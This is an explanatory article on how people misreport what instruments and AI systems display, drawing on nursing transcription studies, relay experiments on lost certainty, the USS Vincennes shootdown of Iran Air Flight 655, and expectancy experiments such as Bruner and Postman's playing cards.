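# When humans misreport what an AI or sensor actually displayed

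## What counts as misreporting a display

A person misreports a display when a machine, such as a thermometer, radar set or chatbot, shows one thing and the person tells someone else, or writes down, something different. People who did not see the output have to rely on the person who did, and to them the result looks much like a machine error, even when the machine worked perfectly.

The *display* is what a machine actually presented to a person at a given moment, whether a number, a symbol, an image or text. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology has a similar term, *indication*, for any value that a measuring instrument or system provides. Unlike a display, an indication can pass from one device to another without anyone seeing it. The *relay* is the person who reads the display and passes its content to someone else or records it. The *report* is what the relay says or writes. A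 *misreport* is a report that differs from the display in its content, in the source it gives for that content or in its certainty, without any intent to deceive.

### One reading, from sensor to action

Suppose a nurse on a night shift phones a doctor about Mrs Hale, the patient in bed 4. Her monitor shows a heart rate of 118 with an upward arrow, which on this model means the rate is above the alarm limit. The monitor also displays "possible atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) under the number. A second screen at the nurses' station repeats the readings for every bed on the ward. The reading goes through ten steps between Mrs Hale's heart and the doctor's decision.

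| Step | When it goes well | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Electrodes pick up each beat; software counts the beats and infers the rhythm | A loose electrode adds false beats to a true rate of 84 |
| Show | The screen presents 118, the arrow and the line of text | The screen freezes on a value from ten minutes earlier |
| Attend | The nurse looks at the readings for bed 4 | At the station, he looks at the row for bed 5 |
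| Read | He sees 118 | He sees 113 |
| Interpret | He takes the arrow to mean "above the limit" | He takes it to mean that the rate is climbing |
| Remember | He holds the number in mind until the doctor answers | A colleague interrupts him, and 118 becomes 108 |
| Speak | He passes on the number and the word "possible" | He tells the doctor that Mrs Hale is in atrial fibrillation |
| Hear | The doctor hears 118 | She hears 180 |
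| Record | She notes 118, with the time, in Mrs Hale's chart | She notes it in another patient's chart |
| Act | She orders a full heart tracing | She picks the wrong test from the menu |

Although Mrs Hale is fictional, the human steps in the middle of the table are close to an official list from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's method for analysing human error in plants and control rooms divides the detection of information into five operations: forming an idea of what to look for, attending to a source, perceiving and classifying what is there, verifying it, and retaining, recording or communicating it. *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) lists the ways each operation fails, such as attending to the wrong source, reading errors, wrong data entry and miscommunication. The NRC treats these failures as probabilistic.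 Memory fades, interruptions disrupt it and similar information interferes with it, so a nurse who gets the number wrong tonight may get it right tomorrow from an identical screen.

The nurse's misreports all happen between looking at the screen and speaking. A loose electrode or a frozen screen changes the display itself, and he could still describe that display accurately. If the doctor mishears him, he hasn't misreported anything, because what he told her was correct. But once she writes 180 in the chart, she is in effect a second relay, and anyone who opens the chart finds a number that no screen showed.

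Each time a reading is copied, there is another chance for error. *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* (Sowan and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit where staff copied blood glucose readings first to a paper log and then to an electronic chart. Mistakes appeared in 2.2% of the values on paper and 8.1% of those in the electronic chart. The largest error was 110 mg/dL, which is more than a normal fasting reading. Even a one-digit error can be fatal. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (2022) describes a case in which a transcription service turned 8 units of insulin into 80 in a discharge summary, and the patient died. That case didn't involve a display, but the doctor who writes 180 for 118 makes the same sort of mistake.

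### Content, source and certainty

An error of *content* is a wrong value in the report, such as 108 when the display showed 118. This kind of error is the easiest to describe, and the easiest to correct for anyone who can still see the screen.

An error of *source* attaches a correct value to the wrong object. The nurse who reads the row for bed 5 may get every digit right, so checking his arithmetic or hearing would not reveal the error. Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is knowing that one has met a piece of information, from source memory, which *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) defines as knowing where, when and how one acquired it. That paper concerns writers who misremember which ideas and sentences they produced with an AI system. Someone who consulted both a chatbot and a medical website can make a similar mistake by recalling a sentence word for word but crediting it to the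 wrong source.

Because that definition includes "when", a correct number with the wrong time is also an error of source. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,391 glucose readings stored by bedside meters at the Royal Melbourne Hospital with the paper charts into which nurses had copied them. The value was wrong in 13% of cases, and the time was wrong by more than five minutes in 36%. A third of those timing errors were longer than fifteen minutes, roughly the time a rapid-acting insulin injection takes to start working. The researchers point out that bedside charts were often in use elsewhere on the ward, so nurses may have had to fill them in later, from memory or notes.

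An error of *certainty* keeps the claim but changes how sure it sounds, as when "possible" becomes "confirmed" or a firm result becomes a vague one. The best evidence comes from economics. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025, *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*) played people one-minute economic forecasts, some of which sounded well founded and others shaky, and paid them to relay the content faithfully in a voice message. Other participants heard either the original or the relayed version. Relaying made shaky forecasts sound firmer and solid ones weaker. After a single relay, listeners' beliefs had lost 34% of their sensitivity to what the forecast predicted and 91% of their sensitivity to how reliable it was.

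When the researchers asked them afterwards, the people who had relayed the prediction still remembered how reliable the original had sounded, and they rated that information as no less important than the prediction. It just hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When a line on the recording screen reminded them to convey both, the difference disappeared. In the paper's 2026 version, Graeber and colleagues state the main result a little more modestly, saying that more than twice as much information was lost about reliability as about the prediction.

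These were economic forecasts in an online experiment, and a nurse trained in handovers may well do better. But the same pattern has appeared among professionals when the stakes were high. According to a RAND retrospective cited by Graeber and colleagues, the 2002 US intelligence estimate about Iraqi weapons lost several qualifiers when officials turned it into an executive summary.

### A faithful report can be false

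A person can report a display accurately and still say something false about the world. Electropedia's *indication* (2001), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, notes that the value an instrument indicates is not necessarily the value of the quantity it is measuring. If a loose electrode has pushed Mrs Hale's displayed rate from 84 to 118, a nurse who reports 118 has relayed the display accurately but told the doctor something untrue about the patient.

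*Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care* (2026) gives a hypothetical case with more at stake. An emergency department monitor shows a fast heart rate, but the nurse takes the patient's pulse by hand and finds it slow. The fast rate is an artefact, and the slow pulse is consistent with a glaucoma medicine that can also affect the heart. If the nurse had reported only the displayed rate, the doctor might have treated the patient for a fast heart rate they did not have.

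The reverse can also happen. Suppose the nurse in this case distrusts the monitor and tells the doctor that it shows a slow rate, because the patient's rate is in fact slow. The doctor now has a true belief about the patient, but the nurse has still misreported the display. This matters because the doctor doesn't learn that the monitor and the pulse disagree, and so doesn't learn that nobody should trust the monitor for the rest of the night. A good report would give both values and say where each came from.

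### Failures that resemble a misreport

Listeners sometimes ignore a correct reading that was relayed accurately. A doctor who has had three false alarms from bed 4 may hear "118" and go back to sleep. Researchers call neglecting a useful machine *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, describes a related habit, *algorithm aversion*, in which people distrust an algorithm and ignore its correct predictions even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them.

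*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes in its description a tendency to discount information that contradicts the output. The bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient in distress because no alarm has sounded. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes for atrial fibrillation because of a mistaken line of text. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of this bias.

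Someone with strong automation bias can still report a display accurately. He may read out a heart rate of 118 exactly as shown and never think to feel for a pulse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a spectrum, from too little trust in a machine to too much. Misreporting is not on that spectrum, because it changes the output before the person making the decision can trust or distrust it. But automation bias and misreporting can occur together. A nurse who thinks the software is never wrong may hear "possible atrial fibrillation" as a diagnosis and pass it on as one.

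Finally, the person relaying the reading may be lying. A nurse who read the display correctly may still tell a bad-tempered doctor "98" to avoid an argument. On the phone he says the same thing as a colleague who made an honest mistake, and an outsider can seldom tell the two apart. Omissions are even harder to classify. Hazara and colleagues found that nurses had left 153 of 378 blood ketone readings off the charts, and all 153 were in the normal range. Staff may have recorded ketones only when they were abnormal. Nobody entered a false number, but a doctor reading the chart could not tell whether a missing result was normal or the test had never been done.

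### Why the listener rarely notices

The doctor on the phone cannot see the monitor. The nurse believes the number he is giving her, so his voice doesn't reveal a mistake. She can check whether the number is plausible, which would catch a heart rate of 1,180 but not an incorrect report of 108. If she walks to the ward ten minutes later, the screen will show a new value, and the old one will be gone unless something stored it.

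The Melbourne errors came to light because, for about eleven months, the hospital happened to have two records of the same readings. Its meters uploaded every reading to a server, while nurses still copied the readings onto the paper charts that doctors used to make decisions. Without a log of what the meters displayed, nobody could have counted the errors. More than half of the wrong glucose values were wrong by enough to matter clinically, by the researchers' threshold, though the researchers could not say whether any patient was harmed.

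Mistakes often lean towards what the people involved already believe, so a plausibility check can miss them when the listener shares that belief. The NRC lists biased expectations, failure to adjust them, and group bias among the things that impair detection, and each has a counterpart in misreporting. *Expectancy bias* is the tendency to see, remember or record what one already expects, as when a nurse who thinks Mrs Hale is recovering reads 118 as 108. *Scenario fixation* is holding to one account of a situation despite contrary readings. American investigators called a form of it "scenario fulfillment" in their *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. *Group reinforcement* is growing more confident in a report because other people repeat it, although none of them has checked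 the display.

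## The USS Vincennes in 1988: what the radar system held and what the crew said

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar system recorded the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, his crew told him the airliner was descending.

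Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* is unusually useful because the ship's computers had stored their data on magnetic tape, which let him compare what the system held with what the crew said they had seen. People still argue about parts of the story. In announcing a talk by Reuben Pitts, who had led the analysis of the tapes, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2009) warned that much of what others had written about the incident was wrong.

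### How a reading reached the captain

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and battle-management system that tracks hundreds of ships and aircraft at once. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. At 0643 Greenwich time the ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats, one of which had shot at its helicopter. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 0647, 27 minutes late, bound for Dubai along an airway that ran almost over the ship. At 0650 a round jammed in the ship's forward gun, and the ship turned hard to bring its other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles.

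The crew tracked aircraft from the combat information center, a darkened room full of consoles. When an operator selected an aircraft, a small character read-out on his console showed its altitude, speed, range and other data as numbers. A separate box, the remote control indicator, showed identification codes. The captain, Will Rogers, sat in front of four large screens that showed a map with symbols and short typed labels but could not show altitude. Rogers had his own read-out but did not usually work from it, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. He relied on an officer beside him, his main adviser on air threats, who relied on operators speaking over a crowded internal voice circuit.

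So the altitude of Flight 655 reached the man with the firing key by voice, through at least two relays.

### Seven minutes, minute by minute

The tapes held two separate measurements of the airliner's altitude. The ship's radar showed it climbing to 13,500 feet at the moment of impact. The airliner's own transponder, a radio that answers electronic queries, had reported 12,900 feet three seconds earlier. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also described a climb. In this case the sensors worked, and the altitude the system held was close to the truth.

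The table below separates what the crew said at the time from what people recalled afterwards. Investigators began their interviews on 6 July, three days after the shootdown, and formal hearings opened a week later. Ranges are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time and range | Recorded altitude, speed and code | Said at the time | Recalled later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647, 47 miles | 900 ft; code 6760 | – | Identification supervisor: code 6675 |
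| 0648, 44 miles | 2,500 ft; 232 knots; 6760 | – | Two men on USS Sides: about 10,000 ft at 400 knots; 3,500 ft at 480 knots |
| 0649, 40 miles | Code 6760; no separate altitude listed | Radio warning: 4,000 ft, 303 knots | – |
| 0650, 34 miles | 6,160 ft; 334 knots; 6760 | Identification supervisor: military code 1100, possible F-14 | The same man: 9,000 ft |
| 0651, 29 miles | 7,000 ft; about 350 knots; 6760 | Radio warnings: 7,000 ft, 350 and 353 knots | Display operator: 8,000 ft and descending |
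| 0652, 25 miles | 8,400 ft; 6760 | Radio warning during this minute: 9,000 ft, 360 knots | Tracking operator: 12,000 ft, then a descent |
| 0652, 20 miles | 10,000 ft; 360 knots; 6760 | Radio warning: 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Missile supervisor: altitude falling |
| 0653, 15 miles | 11,000 ft; about 375 knots; 6760 | Altitudes passed to the captain correct until about here | Air controller: 7,700 ft |
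| 0654, 12 miles | About 12,000 ft and climbing; 380 knots; 6760 | "Descending", over the internal circuit; radio warning: 385 knots | Identification supervisor: 7,800 ft and descending; 445 knots |
| 0654:22, 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 ft; 385 knots; 6760 | – | Tracking operator: 7,800 ft |
| 0654:43, 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 ft; 383 knots; 6760 | – | Air controller: 7,800 ft at 6 miles |

The ship broadcast radio warnings to the aircraft on two distress frequencies and taped them, so they are the best surviving evidence of what the crew were reading off their displays at the time. The warnings were accurate. They put the aircraft at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Even in the final minute, when the captain was hearing that the aircraft was diving, the warning on the military frequency gave a speed of 385 knots, which matched the system.

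One tracking operator had been making the challenges on that frequency. He later remembered that the speeds he gave were about 100 knots slower than those on the other frequency, but the tapes show nearly identical pairs: 303 and 316, 353 and 350, 360 and 360. He also remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was 10 miles away, and told the inquiry, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." He was evidently sincere, but the system had the aircraft more than 5,000 feet higher.

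Several people remembered the airliner as higher than it was when it was far away and lower than it was when it was close. Together, these two errors make a steady climb look like a dive.

Technicians could reconstruct from the tapes which buttons most operators had pressed and what their read-outs showed, but they could not recover the console actions of the captain, his air adviser or the tactical action officer. So nobody knows exactly which aircraft those three had selected in the last minute, and this matters for one of the explanations below.

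### The F-14 that was probably still on the ground

The crew had called the aircraft an F-14 well before anyone persuaded the captain that it was diving. That mistake had a different cause.

A transponder replies to queries in several modes. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, and Flight 655 replied in that mode with the code 6760 for the whole flight. Mode II is a military mode, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus equipped for it. The ship had intelligence linking one Mode II code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. At about 0650 the identification supervisor saw 1100 on his indicator and announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit.

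As far as anyone can tell, the supervisor did see the code. The indicator shows replies from within a "range gate", a band of distance that the operator chooses. On this equipment the gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. According to Fogarty's analysis, the supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed on the airfield, where any military aircraft with its transponder on could reply.

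That morning, layers of air just above the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them well beyond their usual range, an effect called ducting. This could have let a signal from an aircraft on the ground reach the ship. Fogarty concluded that a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the findings, thought this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source. A C-130 that took off as the missiles were leaving the ship was transmitting Mode I code 11, which someone in a hurry could confuse with Mode II code 1100. That might account for some of the later sightings, but it is a weaker explanation for an announcement made four minutes earlier.

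The supervisor seems to have made an error of source, reading four digits correctly but attaching them to the wrong aircraft. He made an error of content when he recalled the civilian code as 6675, since the system held 6760. The investigation attributed the second error to imperfect recall.

The range gate also spoils the tidiest version of the story, in which the machine was right and the people were wrong. Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed". That is fair, but the design let an operator select one aircraft and see a code from another, with no automatic link between the two. The main computer kept a code on file for an aircraft only after matching the two, and it never filed 1100 under Flight 655. The console read-outs drew on that matched data and the indicator did not. A supervisor glancing between them had one display that was right about this aircraft and another that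 was right about a different one. (Fogarty recommended a fix, to which a later section returns.)

Some of the crew had a second reason to believe the aircraft was an F-14. They remembered an earlier alert on the voice circuit and thought it came from the ship's signals intelligence room. The man on duty there denied making it. Fogarty thought the alert probably did come from that room, and Crist thought the supervisor's announcement was enough to settle the identification, whoever had spoken first.

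Then an operator typed the label "F-14" onto the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. The captain's own display now showed the crew's mistake in the same lettering as everything else. If Rogers had told someone that the screen showed an F-14, his report of the display would have been accurate.

### Four explanations of "descending"

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation after Crist and called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake". The main source of the descent reports was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture. He was afraid that the gunboats would distract the senior officers, so he used every gap on the circuit to update them. Witnesses said he was yelling by the end. Crist pointed out that the coordinator's read-out would have shown the exact opposite of what the coordinator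 was reporting. The air adviser also had a read-out directly in front of him, but he passed on the descent as fact without checking it.

**Unconscious distortion.** Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice when it became clear that the tapes and the testimony disagreed. A psychiatrist and a physiologist flew to Bahrain after the hearings had closed. Fogarty's opinion, which draws heavily on theirs, suggests that after the coordinator heard about the military code, he distorted the flow of data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The phrase that made the case famous, "scenario fulfillment", follows in brackets. Fogarty hedged these claims, writing that the coordinator "appears to have" distorted the data and that stress and distortion "may have" played a major role. Later retellings tend to drop the hedges, the kind of loss that Graeber and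 colleagues measured in voice messages.

Rogers never accepted this explanation. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a medical team's report that Rogers printed in his book. The team accepted that expectations can lead people to misread data, but called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread their displays in the same way. Roberts takes this to be the team that had advised Fogarty. But by her dates, the team that spent three days with the crew left on 7 August, after Fogarty had signed his findings on 28 July, so its report may not show the same experts contradicting themselves.

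The five people may not have imagined the same number independently, and the objection is strong only against a theory that says they did. One man whose console had no altitude read-out said he had heard that the target had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet. Another remembered hearing 7,800 feet after the shot. Crowe doubted that the watchstanders had reached their conclusion independently, a problem covered in the later section on crews. If one or two people made the error at the time and the others picked it up from them, there is much less distortion to explain.

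Five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that predictable failures of judgement under stress had contributed to the shootdown. They were working from Fogarty's findings and the reviews of them, so their testimony adds little independent support. "Scenario fulfillment" explains only the direction an error would take, not where the numbers came from.

Fogarty also suggested that after 15 miles the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners mistook for altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers on his own read-out.

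As the aircraft closed from 11 miles to 9, anyone who mistook its range in miles for its altitude in thousands of feet would have thought it was descending 1,000 feet per mile. Crist found the same rate of descent in the coordinator's reports. The coordinator recalled that the missiles were launched when the aircraft was at "10,000 feet at 10 NM", but its recorded altitude at 10 miles was 12,950 feet.

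This explanation assumes only that a tired man was shouting numbers over a bad circuit, not any special psychology. But nobody can check what he said, because the ship did not tape its internal voice traffic. The explanation also doesn't account for the 445 knots, or for the recollections of 7,800 feet, since the missiles hit before the range fell below 8 miles. And it fits poorly with recollections of a descent starting 20 miles out or more, if those recollections have the timing right.

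The number 7,800 appears repeatedly in the testimony. Fogarty traced one instance, an air controller's memory of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles, to a real reading of the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck it. The tapes show the falling wreck at 8,300 feet at 0655:14 and at 6,500 feet ten seconds later, so it passed through 7,800 feet at about 0655:17.

This is the most convincing of the four explanations, but it can explain only what people said afterwards. The controller probably did see that number on his display, but he placed it before the impact instead of after, which is another error of source. Two other men who remembered about 7,000 feet and 6 miles at impact may have done the same. The explanation can't account for the warnings that Rogers heard before he turned the key, because there was no wreck yet.

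The last explanation, which Rogers's defenders prefer, is that a track number was reused. Ships in the area shared what they were tracking over a data link, and each aircraft on the link had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474, while the Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's system correctly matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.

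At 0651 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and briefly used 4474, the airliner's old number, for a friendly American strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, identified this aircraft as an A-6 Intruder, a bomber from the carrier Forrestal, and argued that it was the one the crew saw descending. *The Fog of War*, published by the Navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, adopts this explanation. In that account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American aircraft.

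There is evidence for this. The tapes show that at 0652 one fire-control operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered a speed of 445 knots and a radio operator remembered 450, but Flight 655 never went much above 385. The altitudes also suggest this. The tracking operator remembered Flight 655 at 12,000 feet during that same minute, when it was actually at 8,400.

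Fogarty's report found no "dual designations" of track 4131, meaning that no two aircraft shared that number on the link at the same time, and concludes that "a LINK-11 track crossover problem did not occur". The finding rules out that equipment failure, but not a human mistake involving 4474, the number that was reassigned from one aircraft to another. A person who still had the old number in mind could have asked about it and received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft, even with the link working correctly.

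Some details do not fit the theory, however. The timeline shows only that one operator selecting 4474, and only briefly. The entry gives a single altitude, so it does not show a descent. The track disappeared from the system forty seconds later, and the aircraft would have had to dive at about 6,000 feet per minute to lose 4,100 feet in that time. Anyone who selected it would also have seen a range of about 110 miles beside the altitude, which is hard to reconcile with a threat closing from 15 miles. The coordinator remembered the change to 4131 happening while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least seems to have known the new number. The matching speeds are also weaker evidence than they seem. A man on the Sides remembered 480 knots at a time when the tapes show 232, so people were remembering speeds in the 400s even without a second aircraft to confuse them.

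Another weakness of the exchange in the Navy's history is that no recording can confirm the words if Rogers asked his question over the internal circuit. No recording can rule the exchange out either, because the captain's console actions are also missing. Dotterway wrote her thesis with Rogers's cooperation and under the supervision of Roberts, who later treated it sympathetically. Roberts did not claim to have solved the puzzle, and *The Vincennes incident*, the article she then wrote with Dotterway, presents the transposed numbers as one possible explanation.

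None of the four explanations accounts for everything. The falling wreck explains the 7,800 feet well, and confusion between range and altitude is probably the best available explanation of the live reports. The reused number might account for the speed. Expectation may have made all of these errors easier to make and harder to notice, but the evidence can be explained without assuming that anyone imagined a dive from nothing.

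### How the false figures entered the record

The ship radioed at 0719 that it had shot down an F-14. Eight minutes later, the task force headquarters confirmed the kill in a formal message giving the aircraft's altitude, speed and code. By 1445, the headquarters was calling the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and noting that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

The Vincennes's own detailed message followed at 1630, more than nine and a half hours after the shootdown. It gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, the speed as 445 knots and the codes as 1100 and 6675, and it identified the aircraft as an F-14. All five statements were wrong about Flight 655. Tapes with the correct altitude and speed were still aboard the ship while the message went up the chain of command, and they left by courier two days later.

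The figures then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and diving. Since 445 knots is about 512 miles per hour, he was probably repeating the ship's numbers in different units. He had also said the aircraft was outside its air corridor, but it was about three miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide.

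The message also makes the testimony harder to interpret. By the time investigators started interviewing the crew, the figures of 7,800 feet and 445 knots had been in an official document for three days. Some of the men who gave those figures may have been remembering their displays, and others the message or the conversations that went into it, but we can't tell which from their testimony alone.

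### Would the captain have fired anyway?

Fogarty thought the misreports might have mattered a great deal. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if the system's data had been his only source of tactical information. Crist said that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". But Crowe thought it unlikely that "this one piece of information would have settled the issue", given how much else was uncertain and how little time was left.

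The circumstances support Crowe's argument. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. This one had come from a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight at the ship, and had answered none of the warnings. It gave off no radar signals that could identify it, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Without the F-14 label, Crowe said, the crew would have gone on treating it as "unidentified assumed hostile". Under standing orders, they had to assume that of every aircraft coming out of Iran.

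The timing also helps him, at least in part. The coordinator remembered giving his mile-by-mile reports from 11 miles inwards. On the tapes the aircraft was at 12 miles at 0654:00, and Rogers turned the key five seconds later. It would have reached 11 miles only at about 0654:10, so those particular reports came too late to influence him. Crowe puts the first mention of a descent earlier, between 15 and 12 miles, which gave Rogers perhaps 20 to 30 seconds to take it in before he decided. (Both reviewers describe the aircraft as being about nine miles away when the captain fired. The tapes put it at 10 miles when the first missile left the ship, so even the reviews drifted a little from the record.)

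But Crowe considers whether each error was critical on its own, while Fogarty imagines removing them all. Crowe says the military code was not critical and the position in the airway was a side issue. The altitude probably would not have been decisive either. In Fogarty's scenario, a captain with only the system's data would have known of an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and transmitting only a Mode III code. The errors together could have changed the decision even if none would have done so alone.

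Some evidence also suggests that Rogers would have listened. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and had planned to, but according to Crist he held off at that range because the ship had detected no electronic signals matching an F-14. He might well have waited longer if another indicator had clearly suggested that the aircraft was not hostile. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

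The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the mistakes were not due to negligence and announced that no one would be disciplined. Crist's review had reported one administrative censure, but another copy of the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* includes a memorandum instructing him to withdraw the censure.

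The F-14 label probably did more damage than any other error, including the better-known report that the aircraft was descending. At 0651, when Rogers's adviser asked the task force commander for approval to fire, the altitudes reaching the captain were still correct. The commander could not check the data himself. When he later listed his reasons for agreeing, the first was that the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

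## How expectation changes what people read and write down

The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack, but too much else was going on for anyone to show that this expectation made them misreport even one altitude from their screens. Psychologists can test the effect more cleanly by choosing what a person sees, finding out what the person expects, and comparing both with what the person says.

Expectancy bias can affect perception, memory or the act of recording. A nurse who expects Mrs Hale to be recovering and reports her reading of 118 as 108 may have misread it, misremembered it a minute later, or remembered it correctly but written it down wrong. The doctor gets 108 in each case, but the remedies differ. Looking at the screen for longer helps only with misreading, and writing the number down at once helps only with forgetting. Neither prevents a slip of the pen. Most experiments record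 only what people reported, so they often can't show which error occurred.

### Black hearts and red spades

In the classic experiment on perception, Bruner and Postman (1949, *On the Perception of Incongruity*) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. They used a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a precisely timed instant. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The researchers showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every flash, the student had to report everything they saw or thought they saw.

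On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and reversed cards at 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card. After one second, they still got about one in ten reversed cards wrong.

All but one of the students at some point took a reversed card for an ordinary one, often with complete confidence. They reported a red six of spades as an ordinary six of spades or six of hearts, depending on whether they went by shape or colour. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Other reports gave a colour between the actual and expected ones, such as a purple six of hearts or a six of clubs "illuminated by red light". Half the students reported in-between colours for the red spades and clubs, but only 15% did so for the ordinary red cards. Paint alone doesn't explain the difference, because although the researchers had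 repainted the red cards by hand and admitted that the match was a bit muddy, they had used the same paint on the ordinary hearts and diamonds.

Students recognised reversed cards faster once they knew that such cards existed. They needed 360 milliseconds when a reversed card was the first card they saw, 230 after seeing one reversed card, and 84 after seeing two or three. Bruner and Postman credited most of this improvement to changed expectations, though they conceded that their design did not separate the effect of expectation from that of practice on the equipment. Their best argument against practice is that students who had warmed up on normal cards took 420 milliseconds to recognise their first reversed card, slightly longer than students with no warm-up.

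Six students noticed that the symbols were pointing the wrong way while they were still naming the wrong suit. They had evidence that something was off before they could say what it was. When someone relaying what a screen shows is in that position, even the fact that it looks odd is worth passing on.

The playing-card experiment is good evidence that people fill in missing information from expectation. A student who glimpses a red spade for a hundredth of a second and says "black" is relying on every other spade they have seen, and with a normal pack they would be right. The experiment is weaker evidence that expectation overrides information people can plainly see, such as a reading on a nurse's monitor. The best support for that stronger claim is that students still got some cards wrong after a full second, but by then those students had seen the same card about fifty times and had often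 committed themselves aloud to a wrong answer.

Although the experiment is famous, FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and classes the outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung describe their findings as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". This directly challenges Bruner and Postman's explanation that people ward off the unexpected for as long as they can.

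People can still misreport a display that stays put, even though they have more time to look at it. *Artifacts in Behavioral Research*, part of a 1997 book by the psychologists Ralph Rosnow and Robert Rosenthal, retells the story of a radiologist who looked at an X-ray of a patient with a button stuck in the throat and assumed the button was on the patient's vest, where a button would be expected. The radiologist saw the button clearly but mistook its source, so more viewing time would not necessarily have corrected the error.

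### Remembering what ought to have happened

Evidence about memory is harder to interpret. *Magic and memory*, a paper on conjuring and eyewitness testimony, describes an experiment in which a pretend medium at a fake séance suggested that a stationary table was moving. Around a third of the witnesses later reported that it had moved, and believers in the paranormal made this mistake more often than disbelievers.

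In a second set of séances, the medium suggested that an object had stayed still when a trick had in fact moved it. Believers were no more likely than disbelievers to accept this. They were more easily swayed than disbelievers only when the suggestion agreed with what they already thought, which is a reason to doubt that believers are simply more suggestible people.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the suggestion had changed what the witnesses saw, what they remembered or both. It may have changed neither, because some people in an experiment say what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

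Isolating errors of memory requires comparing what a person said at the time with what the same person said later. The Vincennes tapes allow this comparison for the operator who broadcast accurate warnings and later remembered an altitude thousands of feet too low. In the voice-message experiment by Graeber and colleagues, speakers could still recall what they had left out, which suggests that the omissions arose during reporting instead.

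### Errors on the record sheet

The best-known early test of recording errors came out of a dispute about telepathy. In the 1930s Joseph Banks Rhine of Duke University claimed that people could guess hidden cards more often than chance allowed. John Kennedy, a psychologist at Stanford, held a post endowed by a believer in psychic phenomena and used the money to attack Rhine's results. Time's *Unconscious Whispering* describes his best-known effort, in which he showed that a "sender" could give a "receiver" faint sound cues without realising it. The article also lists clerical mistakes among the explanations that Rhine's opponents thought he had not ruled out.

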